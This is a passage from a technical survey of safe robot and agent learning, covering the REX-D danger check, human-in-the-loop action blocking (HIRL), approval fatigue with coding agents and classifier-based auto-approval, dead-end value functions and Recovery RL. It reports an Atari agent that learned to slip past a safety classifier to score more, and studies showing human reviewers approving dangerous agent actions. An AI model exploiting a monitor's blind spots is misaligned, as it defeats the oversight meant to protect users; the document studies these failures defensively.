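| Outcome | With danger check | Standard REX-D |
|---|---|---|
| One pile, nothing broken | 10 (67%) | 9 (60%) |
| Two piles, nothing broken | 3 (20%) | 0 |
| Something broken | 2 (13%) | 6 (40%) |
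| Mean reward when nothing broke | 3.54 | 3.58 |

If only a single pile counts as success, the two models performed almost equally, with ten successful runs against nine. The careful model had four fewer runs with breakages, and three of those four correspond to runs in which it made two piles instead. So most of the benefit came from using a slower way to finish, which is useful for a robot to learn but is a different skill from stacking dishes better.

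The careful model's mean reward is slightly lower only because the means exclude runs in which the robot broke something. If the robot broke one object in each of those runs and they otherwise went like a successful single-pile run, the average reward over all 15 runs would be about 2.9 for the careful model and 1.6 for the standard one.

The standard model's successful runs all ended in a single pile, but their average reward was 0.20 lower than the 3.78 averaged by the careful model's single-pile runs. Each action lowers the reward by 0.05, so the difference equals about four extra actions per run. The reason is unclear. The danger check may have led to demonstrations that improved the plans generally, or the standard model may have learned worse rules by chance.

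The teacher could answer questions during the eight learning episodes, but nobody vetoed bad actions during the 15 test runs that then measured the learned model. This is the right test for a robot that will work alone after training. It is less informative about a robot that can keep asking questions, which might well break fewer dishes. The thesis doesn't report how many questions the teacher answered on this task or how many dishes fell while the robots were learning, so the only test on a real arm gives no measure of human effort or damage during training.

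Martínez Martínez blames imperfect perception and movement for the two runs in which the careful robot broke something. He expects little further progress unless perception and movement improve, which seems reasonable, since adding a rule that a grip sometimes slips doesn't make the gripper hold better.

### How much 15 runs can establish

A drop in breakages from 40% to 13% sounds large, but it is the difference between six runs and two. Fisher's exact test asks how easily chance could produce such a split. There were eight runs with breakages among the 30. If the two models were equally likely to break something, those eight would be spread at random over the two groups of 15, and the probability that exactly $x$ of them fall to the careful model is

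$$P(X = x) = \frac{\binom{8}{x}\binom{22}{15-x}}{\binom{30}{15}}$$

Adding the terms for $x = 0$, 1 and 2 gives 0.107. An equally lopsided split in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.21. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05. The 95% intervals for the two breakage rates are also wide, from about 4% to 38% for the careful model and from 20% to 64% for the standard one.

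This doesn't mean the method failed. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a guide to evaluating robot policies, recommends using a Bayesian calculation to find a more useful figure, the probability that the policy with the lower success rate is really the better one. In its worked example, one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 attempts and the other in 11 of 17, which gives a probability of 0.11. The same calculation for the dishes gives about 0.06. Anyone choosing between the two dishes models should take the careful one, but a chance of about 6% that it is the wrong choice is too high to consider the matter settled.

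The test was too small to reliably distinguish breakage rates of 13% and 40%. With 15 runs per method, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size is below 40%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calculates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% and a 70% success rate takes about 356 independent trials per policy. The same formula gives 42 runs per method for the breakage rates here, or closer to 50 if the comparison uses Fisher's test. Even 42 is optimistic, because small experiments often exaggerate an effect. If the true rates were 20% and 40%, each method would need about 80 runs.

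Researchers can now compare robots using fewer trials. If both robots start from the same arrangements of dishes, their results can be compared in pairs, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) puts the number of matched pairs needed to detect a 20-point difference at 57. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a test that lets the experimenter stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The test needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard methods, and it distinguished policies faster when it measured graded progress instead of success or failure. The dish task would suit this approach because its reward already ranks one pile above two piles and two piles above a breakage.

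Each method produced only one model, which was tested 15 times. More tests of the same two models wouldn't show how much of the difference between them came from the method and how much from luck in training. What a robot learns in eight episodes depends partly on luck. It may not see a plate slide off a cup, and even if it does, the greedy learning program may settle on the wrong rule. With a second pair of robots trained the same way, the careful robot could have done no better than the standard one, or even worse. The four unexplained extra actions are a hint that the two models differed in more than caution. The Tireworld tests don't have this problem, because each of the 2,500 runs trained a new robot.

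Tests on real arms are slow, and small tests remain common. *SuperSuit* (2026), a paper on teaching mobile robots to handle objects, used 20 real attempts per task and one training run per condition. It states that its error intervals exclude variation between training runs.

### Missing comparisons

All three tests use standard REX-D, which has no danger check, as the baseline. They show that adding the check improves results, but not whether a simpler method would have done as well.

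The most obvious control is to give standard robots the same amount of teaching. In Tireworld the careful robots received one more demonstration than the others, so the teacher could give every standard robot an extra demonstration at an arbitrary moment. If those robots also reached 98%, the benefit would come from the additional teaching, and the excuses and risk estimates would add little. I expect the timing to matter in the peg assembly, where the robot has to notice that one particular demonstration is missing. It is harder to guess whether timing matters in Tireworld.

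More exploration is another candidate. Martínez and colleagues say the danger check has the advantage of working in Tireworld without a high exploration threshold, but they don't test how high a threshold standard REX-D would need to do as well. They set it at two experiences per rule, or three in a later comparison with V-MIN, and at three some standard robots still settled on the short road. A car that makes seven drives to places with spare tyres has a 95% chance of getting at least one flat there ($1 - 0.65^7 \approx 0.95$), after which it would request a demonstration and learn to change the tyre. The threshold would have to be higher than seven, since drives on the short road count towards the same rule. The extra drives are easy to run in a simulator. On a real arm, where an attempt can take minutes and may drop a peg, asking a teacher one question is probably easier.

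A larger penalty would not help in Tireworld. For a car that can't change a tyre, the estimated risk of getting stranded is higher on the long road than on the short one (58% against 35% on the simplified map), so a penalty for getting stranded pushes it further towards the short road, which is the wrong choice. With the dishes, a larger penalty might have worked. Both models already included a penalty of 5 per broken object, which makes a risk of up to 19% acceptable when joining two piles. Raising the penalty to 20 would lower that limit to just under 5%. A standard robot whose rules included the risk of a fall might then also have left two piles, the choice that accounts for most of the careful robot's advantage.

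V-MIN, which requests help when the expected reward is too low, is the closest competitor. Martínez Martínez tested it on the same Tireworld problem in 250 runs, and it always learned the safe road. It needed 3.9 demonstrations on average, compared with 2.7 for standard REX-D, an increase close to that from the danger check. The thesis does not compare the two methods directly, and their settings differed. V-MIN had an exploration threshold of three, and its minimum reward was just below the best achievable value, which the teacher of a new task would not know.

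Tests of V-MIN also give some idea of how much teaching good stacking requires. In a simulated version of the tableware task, with three plates, a cup and a fork, raising the minimum reward from 1.2 to 2.2 and then to 3.2 increased the average number of demonstrations from 1.4 to 5.3 and then to 8.1. The single extra demonstration in Tireworld may therefore be a poor guide to the human effort needed for the real-arm result.

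None of the tests included a teacher who watches throughout and can stop any action. Unlike the confirmation method, such a teacher could prevent the first accident as well as repeats, but would have to attend to every step.

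## A person who checks every action, and a model trained to take over the checking

Watching every step takes a person a lot of time, because deep RL agents (those that use neural networks) can need millions of steps to master a simple video game. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) therefore had a person check every action for only the first few hours. A classifier trained to imitate the person's decisions then took over the checking. Their agents are weak by current standards, but companies now use similar automated checks on AI agents that run commands on people's computers.

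### How the blocking works

Saunders and colleagues call the scheme HIRL, for Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning. The person sits between the agent and its environment, and each step goes as follows:

1. The agent observes state $s$ and proposes action $a$.
2. If the person considers $a$ acceptable, it takes effect as usual.
3. If the person considers $a$ catastrophic, they send a safe action $a^*$ instead. The agent observes the state to which $a^*$ leads and receives a penalty $r^*$ in place of the normal reward $R(s,a^*)$.
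4. The system records $s$, $a$ and whether the person blocked the action.

An action is "catastrophic" if the person finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. The person allows actions that are only clumsy or wasteful. These decisions serve as the definition of harm, so nobody has to write one down.

The agent isn't told when someone blocks its action. In an earlier design, from *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), an agent that tries to step into a lava pit observes only that it stayed on its square and received a penalty of at least 200. Because this kind of blocking uses only ordinary states and rewards, it works with any RL algorithm.

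The recorded decisions are then used to train the "Blocker", a neural network that scores each proposed action using the game image. It blocks any action that scores above a threshold. Missing a catastrophe is much worse than blocking a harmless move, so the threshold can start very low, which blocks many harmless moves, and then rise until the agent can learn the game.

The Blocker also needs a substitute action. Saunders and colleagues used a simple rule for each game instead of training the network to choose one:

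| Game | Catastrophe | Substitute action |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | the paddle gets close to the bottom of the screen | always "up" |
| Space Invaders | the player shoots its own defensive barriers | the same action without firing |
| Road Runner | the player loses a life on level 1 | the agent chooses again |

In Road Runner the Blocker never stops the action with the lowest score, so that the agent always has a move left. If every move is fatal, the Blocker still allows one of them.

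### Results on three games

Two of the authors watched the agent for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at full speed. Without oversight, an agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With HIRL there were none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but even at the lower rate, 16 million frames contain about 1,600 deaths.

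Blocking did not seem to make the games harder to learn. The blocked agents improved faster than agents that only received penalties, and ended with much better scores. The scores appear to include the penalties, so part of the gap probably comes from penalties for catastrophes rather than worse play. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

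Pong and Space Invaders were easy because the catastrophes in each game look alike. In Space Invaders, however, after the overseer had blocked a few shots at the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it and never went near the other two. Collecting examples at those two barriers would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so the researchers started some games with the agent in the middle or on the right.

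In Road Runner, the agent plays a bird chased by a coyote and can die in many ways. It can score more by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of level 1, where it earns more points than on level 2. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top edge of the screen to the corner and wait there for the coyote. The training images had probably contained nothing similar, and the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. An RL agent that earns more by getting past a classifier such as the Blocker is in effect searching for the classifier's mistakes, and a high score on held-out examples from the first few hours is weak evidence that the classifier will withstand that search.

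### Why penalties alone did not work

The comparison agents received the same kind of penalty for a catastrophe, but their actions were no longer blocked after the initial oversight. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a whole game, so it could never gain overall by causing a catastrophe. The agents learned to avoid catastrophes most of the time, but their catastrophe rate never appeared to reach zero.

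Lipton and colleagues' explanation for this, that an agent forgets a danger once it stops experiencing it, was plausible but hard to separate from ordinary random exploration. Saunders and colleagues separated the two in Pong. They took an agent that had mastered the game under HIRL and counted how often it still *attempted* a catastrophe, with learning switched on or off and with random or fixed choice of actions:

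| | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among actions | 0.012 per game | 0.003 per game |
| Always the highest-rated action | 0.079 per game | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't help while the agent was still learning, but switching off learning did. While the agent kept learning, its probability of taking a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. The Blocker avoids this problem because it stops learning after its own training.

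### The block has to come before the dead end

Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that are "locally avoidable", meaning that a correction just beforehand can prevent them. For example, a Pong paddle about to enter the forbidden zone can always move up. Losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive mistake may have happened hundreds of frames earlier, and by the end no move can save the point. The overseers therefore only had to recognise that a catastrophe was about to happen and press the right button, which required no skill at the games.

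With dead-end states, that is too late. The person has to block the action that would take the robot out of its viability kernel, because after that there is no safe $a^*$ to substitute. Abel and colleagues give the example of a car with a lot of momentum, where the person has to recognise the danger some time before the collision. For a car at speed $v$ with braking deceleration $b$, and a person who takes $t$ seconds to react, the distance at which they must notice the danger is

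$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The car from the earlier example travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. With a one-second reaction time, the person has to notice the danger from 60 metres away. If they first wait two seconds to see whether the car will brake by itself, they have to notice it from 100 metres away. Slowing down a game removes the $vt$ term, as does having a robot hold still until someone approves its next move. A robot arm can usually wait for approval before it places a peg, but a moving car can't.

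Early blocks are also harder for a model to imitate. At 30 metres from an obstacle, a car travelling at 20 metres per second can no longer avoid a crash, while one travelling at 10 has plenty of room. The Blocker took a single image as its input, so it could not have distinguished the two cases. A Blocker for dead ends would need at least the car's speed, and probably a prediction of where an action leads.

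### How the hours grow

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time $C$ needed to train a Blocker as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person takes per observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of observations the person has to look at for each one. For Pong this gives

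$$0.8\ \text{s} \times 166 \times 120 = 15{,}936\ \text{s} \approx 4.4\ \text{hours}$$

The checking took little time because the agent was clumsy and attempted a catastrophe every 166 observations. After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to keep its paddle out of the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen, and $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. With an agent this careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken $0.8 \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9.6$ million seconds, which is 111 days without a break or 333 eight-hour working days. A person can't judge an observation in much less than 0.1 seconds, and even at that speed the job would take 333 hours.

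Slow learning also adds to the person's hours when some dangers appear only late in a task, because the person has to keep watching until the agent gets there. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, agents of that time might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges they can fall from, which would take at least a year to watch. In a shorter conference version of the paper, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) say that Space Invaders needed 4 hours of labelling, whereas watching all of training would have taken 125 hours. At their labelling rate of 40,000 frames in 4 hours, 5 million frames would take 500 hours. The 125-hour figure fits if the 5 million includes frames the agent skipped, since it acted only on every fourth.

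The formula covers training the Blocker but not testing its reliability. If a Blocker catches all of $n$ test catastrophes, its true miss rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 500 therefore takes about 1,500 catastrophes, or 55 hours at the Pong rate. This bound holds only while the agent keeps attempting the same kinds of catastrophe, which the Road Runner agent did not.

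Saunders and colleagues suggest lowering $\rho$ with agents that seek out catastrophes early, while the person is there to block them. They also suggest letting the person rest while the agent is far from danger or in familiar territory, but then the program that decides when to call the person back must never miss a new danger. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that, in general, an agent either keeps asking its mentor for help for ever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is regular enough that an algorithm could learn it in a setting where mistakes are harmless, the share of steps on which the agent asks can fall towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward, which follow an ordinary learning algorithm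 and ask for help in unfamiliar situations.

### How often people approve the wrong action

The Road Runner experiment shows that the person checking actions can make mistakes. After the early Blocker failed, the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the 20,000 labels and trained it again, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20. They had made these errors even though they designed the experiment and were watching a slowed-down game for one kind of event.

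Abel and colleagues show that a person can filter actions usefully even with imperfect estimates of their value. If the estimates are never off by more than $\beta$, and the person blocks an action only when they rate it more than $2\beta$ below their top-rated action, they will never block the best action, and any action they allow will be at most $4\beta$ worse than the best. In the earlier peg example, placing a flat peg directly was worth 0.80 and standing it up first was worth 0.93. To be sure of blocking the direct placement, the person would have to judge both values to within about 0.03. A move that loses everything is much easier to catch, provided the person can tell that it does.

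In recent tests with software agents, people did far worse at catching dangerous actions than small errors in judgement would explain. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, traditionally asked users for approval before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Only 143, or 13.6%, blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so these numbers may be too pessimistic. But real users approve 97% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with approval requests turned off.

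Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. This fatigue also causes damage outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request showed a command without making its effect clear.

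Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because people also approve bad actions in short sessions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who decided on every action approved those seven 40% of the time. Some of the seven were harmless, such as a call to the airport, but 12 of the 34 people let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet. They spent about 8 seconds per action, during which the car in the earlier example would travel 160 metres.

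People who check actively can still check the wrong things. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where they found few defects as on tasks where they found many.

People can see a robot's dangerous actions, but they tend to wait until the danger is visible before they intervene. In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) asked 33 people to say "stop" when a robot made a mistake in a pick-and-place task. The robot's screen eyes could show the object or plate it was about to use. With this display, people stopped the robot about a second earlier on average, at 4.7 instead of 5.5 seconds when it went for the wrong object and at 14.6 instead of 15.8 seconds when it chose the wrong plate. A few stopped the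 wrong placement about 10 seconds earlier. Most seemed to notice the robot looking at the wrong plate but waited until the arm moved.

Supervisors in other robot studies had the same habit. Eight people supervising simulated robot arms in *Q-OIL* (2026) tended to step in once progress had stalled. One participant in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) gave a robot stuck against a wall 10 to 20 seconds, because it sometimes freed itself. Waiting is sensible when the only loss is time. But in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), some people supervising simulated agents also waited to see whether the agent would recover, and some took control too late to prevent a crash. A supervisor who waits for visible trouble will miss most dead ends, even though they will catch most locally avoidable catastrophes.

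### Fewer questions and better explanations

One response is to explain the consequences of an action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, study a problem that resembles a dead end, in which a step looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what came before. For example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file that it has filled with raw invoice rows. Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, using one of four displays:

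| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Exact action, user's original instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which doubled the time per decision. The extra gain from the one-sentence statement of the consequence is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 20 points better to 4 points worse. The statement didn't help when the harm depended on several steps, since reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with it and 7 of 30 with the log. Half of the requests were unsafe, which would keep reviewers alert. Dangerous requests are rare in normal use, so error rates there are probably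 higher.

Better interfaces can also mislead reviewers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a new interface for reviewing an agent's work made people more confident, especially when they were wrong.

Martínez and colleagues' robot asks only about flagged actions. Asking less often may reduce fatigue, but the evidence is mixed. In another arm of Yan's study, people first set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of action. This cut the number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but people approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about, and they blocked less overall, by about 20 percentage points. Most had chosen "ask" for nearly everything, and setting the rules may have made them less suspicious of the requests they still received.

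*When Should Users Check?* (2025) decides when to ask the user by comparing the time a question takes with the expected time to find a mistake, correct it and redo the work. In a test with 48 people, this cut completion time by 13.5% compared with asking only at the end, and 81% preferred it. The calculation assumes that work can be redone, so a designer would have to treat irreversible actions separately.

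Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and conclude that an approval request should make clear whether the user can undo the action. They also warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists flagging irreversible actions and reviewing whole plans before execution. Anthropic's usage data gives some support for reviewing plans, since people reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests, though many of those rejections may be unrelated to safety. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, place more responsibility on employers, who they say should rotate reviewers, train them to notice their own fatigue and keep up their skill at the underlying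 task.

Anthropic responded by replacing most of the approval requests with a classifier, which it made the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. Anthropic has an interest in the result and gives no rate of wrongly blocked safe commands for that test, but the gap between the classifier and the testers is very large. The testers caught only 6 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

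This is a problem for HIRL in particular, because its Blocker learns from the person's decisions. A Blocker trained on these testers' decisions would have learned to let through about six in seven dangerous commands. The labels have to come from people who are looking for a specific danger and have time to check their work, as Saunders and colleagues did in the end with Road Runner. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense only if users check those few changes much more carefully than its testers checked commands.

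## Learning a score for dead-end risk and handing control to a recovery policy

A classifier such as the Blocker copies the judgements of the person who trained it, including the mistakes. A robot can avoid this by learning from how its own attempts end. Someone still has to define failure, but a sensor or a short program can often detect it (a block has tipped over, an arm has touched an obstacle), and nobody has to judge individual actions. The delay between entering a dead-end state and failing still makes learning hard, because the robot has to trace each failure back to the action that made it unavoidable.

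### A value that equals −1 at every dead end

Fatemi and colleagues handle this by having the agent learn a second value function alongside the usual one for its task. *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020), a patent application by two of the same researchers, describes the details. The second value function has its own rewards, which are −1 for reaching an undesired final state and 0 for every other step, with no discounting ($\gamma = 1$).

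An attempt can end only once, so its total is −1 if it ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't. The expected total is therefore minus the probability of failure. Let $Q_D(s,a)$ be this expected total when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as safely as possible. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* breaks it down as

$$Q_D(s,a) = -(d + f + m)$$

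Here $d$ is the probability that the action leads directly to a dead-end state, and $f$ is the probability that it causes immediate failure. $m$ is the probability that neither happens but the agent fails later through bad luck, despite making the best choices.

A state is a dead end if and only if every action in it is worth −1, because that value means even the safest choices are certain to end in failure. Once the agent has learned these values, it can recognise a dead end without knowing the transition function.

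Discounting would undermine this. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an action that led to certain failure after three further steps would have a value of −0.73, and one that led to it after 30 further steps would have a value of −0.04. The second action would have about the same value as one with a 4% chance of failing immediately and no other risk.

### A cap on probability is weaker than a veto

The agent uses these values to limit how often it tries dangerous actions. Under the condition that Fatemi and colleagues call security, if an action leads to a dead end or immediate failure with probability at least $p$, the agent may choose it with probability at most $1-p$. The agent doesn't know $p$, but it can satisfy the condition by keeping to

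$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

This works because $d + f$ is at least $p$ and $m$ is never negative, so $1 + Q_D = 1 - d - f - m$ is never more than $1-p$.

Suppose an action has a 30% chance of leading into a dead-end state and carries no other danger. Its value is −0.3, so the agent may choose it up to 70% of the time. At that limit, the agent enters a dead end on $0.7 \times 0.3 = 21\%$ of its visits to that state. If it has to pass through ten such states, its chance of entering a dead end is about 90%. A veto would remove the action altogether, whereas the cap does so only when an action is certain to lead to a dead end, which makes the limit 0.

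The simplest policy based on the cap is the secure random walk, in which the agent picks actions at random in proportion to their caps:

$$\pi(s,a) = \frac{1 + Q_D(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \left(1 + Q_D(s,a')\right)}$$

If the only alternative to the 30% action is a completely safe one, the agent picks the risky action $0.7/1.7 = 41\%$ of the time. It then enters a dead end on about 12% of visits, only slightly below the 15% it would reach by choosing between the two evenly. In very dangerous states, the caps can add up to less than 1, so no policy can satisfy them all. For example, four actions that each carry an 80% risk have caps of 0.2 each, which total 0.8.

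All values start at 0, which Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri call a "presumption of innocence". Every action is allowed at first, so the agent learns about a danger only by encountering it. The method therefore suits simulators, where failure does little harm and a strict veto might keep the agent from ever finding the goal.

The secure random walk works very well when wrong moves are certain to fail. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri tested it on a game in which the agent has to cross a bridge and any step off it starts a fall of random length. They report that training with three common exploration methods can take millions of attempts on bridges of length 11, 13 and 15. With the secure random walk, the agent learned to cross a bridge of length 25 in fewer than 3,000 attempts, where they estimate that ordinary Q-learning could need tens of millions. That estimate is plausible, because if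 a random step falls off half the time, as in the earlier bridge example, the expected number of attempts is roughly $2^{25}$, or 34 million. The secure agent needs far fewer because it soon stops repeating fatal steps at squares it has already visited.

Avoiding dead ends in this way provably doesn't stop Q-learning from finding the best policy for the task, as long as the agent keeps visiting all the other states. On a bridge of length 11, agents learned fastest when they spent all their training time on secure exploration rather than on following their current best policy.

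The hospital study applied the same value function to records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. It estimated that 12% of the treatments given to patients who died had reduced their chances of survival, including some given 24 hours before death. The values also indicated serious deterioration 4 to 8 hours before the clinical interventions in the records, although records alone can't show that a different treatment would have saved anyone.

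### Recovery RL adds a second policy

A cap or a veto rules out actions, but a robot that is already sliding towards danger may need to take a specific action, such as braking or lifting its gripper. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains a task policy only to maximise the reward and a separate recovery policy only to get the robot away from danger.

1. Before training, a person or a simple program steers the robot into failures on purpose and records every step. The recordings don't have to show the task.
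2. A safety critic learns from the recordings to score how likely each action is to end in failure. The recovery policy learns to choose actions with low scores.
3. During training, the task policy proposes an action and the critic scores it.
4. If the score is at or below a threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$, the robot carries out the action. If the score is higher, the recovery policy chooses the action instead.
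5. The robot records what happened and updates both policies and the critic.

The critic's score satisfies

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\right]$$

where $c$ is 1 if $s$ is a failure state and 0 otherwise, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. Apart from the positive sign, the main difference from the dead-end value function is the discount. A certain failure $k$ steps ahead now scores $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^k$, so the discount and the threshold together decide how early the recovery policy takes over. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.85$ and a threshold of 0.35, it takes over when a certain failure is six steps away ($0.85^6 \approx 0.38$) but not when it is seven steps away ($0.85^7 \approx 0.32$). Those settings would be useless for the earlier braking car, which was doomed 20 decisions before it hit anything.

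The task policy learns from records that pair its proposed action with the outcome, even when the recovery policy chose a different action. If the task policy proposes to grab a block and the recovery policy backs the gripper away instead, the robot stores the outcome as the result of grabbing. The task policy then learns that grabbing from this position makes no progress, and it starts to propose something else. When Thananjeyan and colleagues stored the actions the robot actually carried out, the task policy couldn't connect its proposals with their results, and the robot rarely completed its task.

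The recovery policy can be model-free or model-based. The model-free version is a neural network trained to output the action with the lowest score. The model-based version learns to predict how the scene will change, simulates many short sequences of actions, and carries out the first action of the sequence with the lowest total score.

### Tests with blocks and a surgical robot

Two of the six simulated tasks involved manipulation. In the first, a gripper had to lift a red block out of a group without toppling any block, and a tilt of 15 degrees counted as a failure. The second added another arm that moved in and out of the workspace, and touching that arm also counted as a failure. Any failure ended the attempt. To collect failures for the recordings, a program steered the gripper towards the red block and added random jerks when the gripper got close.

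The main physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, cable-driven arms that are hard to control precisely. Using only images from an overhead camera, the robot had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. This tested safe reaching more than manipulation, since the robot didn't pick anything up.

| | Lifting a block | Lifting a block near a moving arm | Surgical robot |
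|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded steps before training | 20,000 | 20,000 | 6,000 |
| Recorded steps with a failure state | 363 | 896 | 649 |
| Recovery policy | model-based | model-based | model-free |
| Discount and threshold | 0.85, 0.35 | 0.85, 0.25 | 0.55, 0.05 |
| Warning before a certain failure | 6 steps | 8 steps | 5 steps |
| Training runs per method | 10 | 10 | 3 |

The warning times follow from the formula and assume a perfect critic.

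Thananjeyan and colleagues compared the method with six others in simulation. One ignored failures, and one subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for each failure. The other four used a safety critic trained on the same recordings, but to train a single policy to balance reward against risk. One of these four also rejected any proposed action above the risk threshold and sampled again until one was acceptable. The comparison fairly directly tests whether a separate recovery policy helps, since most of the other methods used the same information about danger.

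The main measure was the ratio

$$\frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{failures} + 1}$$

counted over all of training. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times as high as that of the next best method in the simulated tasks, and 3 times as high on the surgical robot. The paper shows the separate totals of successes and failures only as curves. In the first block task, Recovery RL with the model-based policy had the most successes and the fewest failures of all the methods. With the moving arm, it had fewer successes than the next best method, so its better ratio there came from having fewer failures. The model-free version did much less well on both block tasks, probably because planning ahead makes up for some of the critic's errors.

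The ratio strongly rewards caution. A robot with 199 successes and 19 failures scores 10, while one with 59 successes and 2 failures scores 20. The ratio also leaves out failures in the recordings. On the surgical robot, 649 of the steps recorded before training included a failure state. Those failures happened under controlled conditions, which is better than a half-trained policy crashing at full speed, but they still wear out hardware and take someone's time. Leaving them out doesn't distort the comparison with methods that used the same recordings, but the method that ignored failures and the one with the fixed penalty didn't use those recordings.

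The robot may need far fewer recordings than the main tests used. In the first block task, Recovery RL still did well with 1,000 recorded steps, which would include about 18 failure states at the same proportion as in the main tests. It did much worse without any training on recordings. Freezing the critic and the recovery policy after that training hurt performance less.

Two features of the comparison make the size of Recovery RL's advantage somewhat uncertain. The researchers chose the discount and threshold to suit Recovery RL and used the same values for the other methods, though they tuned those methods' penalties separately. On the surgical robot, they compared Recovery RL with only two methods, the one that ignored failures and one that trained a single policy with an adjustable penalty for risk, with three runs each. Recovery RL was generally more successful and safer than both.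 It also beat them in a second physical test, in which the robot had to avoid an invisible forbidden zone. These 2020 results support separating the two policies more strongly than they support any particular estimate of the benefit.

### When the robot could have called a person

Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded whether the recovery policy was already in control when each failure occurred. In the first block task, the model-based recovery policy was in control for 98% of failures. Since the critic had detected the danger in these cases, they suggest that a robot with a weak recovery policy could call a human supervisor once that policy is in control.

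That would work only if the warning came in time. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that this group also includes failures where the critic reacted too late. By then, the robot may already have been in a dead-end state where a person couldn't help either. The 98% figure doesn't separate late warnings from bad recovery actions. To tell them apart, one could restart the simulation at each warning and search for a sequence of actions that avoids the failure.

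In the other tasks, the critic often gave no warning before a failure. The model-based recovery policy was in control during only 27% of the moving arm's failures and none of the surgical robot's. A person on call would not have been alerted before any of the surgical robot's collisions, so the critic was the weak point in that obstacle test, where it had to estimate risk from small camera images.

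### Scoring a state by the best possible recovery

Zhang and colleagues found a different fault in the critic: it can rate safe states as dangerous. For example, a gripper next to a glass at the edge of a table might have four possible moves, three that knock the glass off and one that draws back safely. An untrained task policy that moves at random will break the glass three times out of four, so a critic that scores the state by this policy gives it a risk of 0.75. The robot then avoids the edge of the table and never learns to work there, even though the state is safe because a competent policy would draw back.

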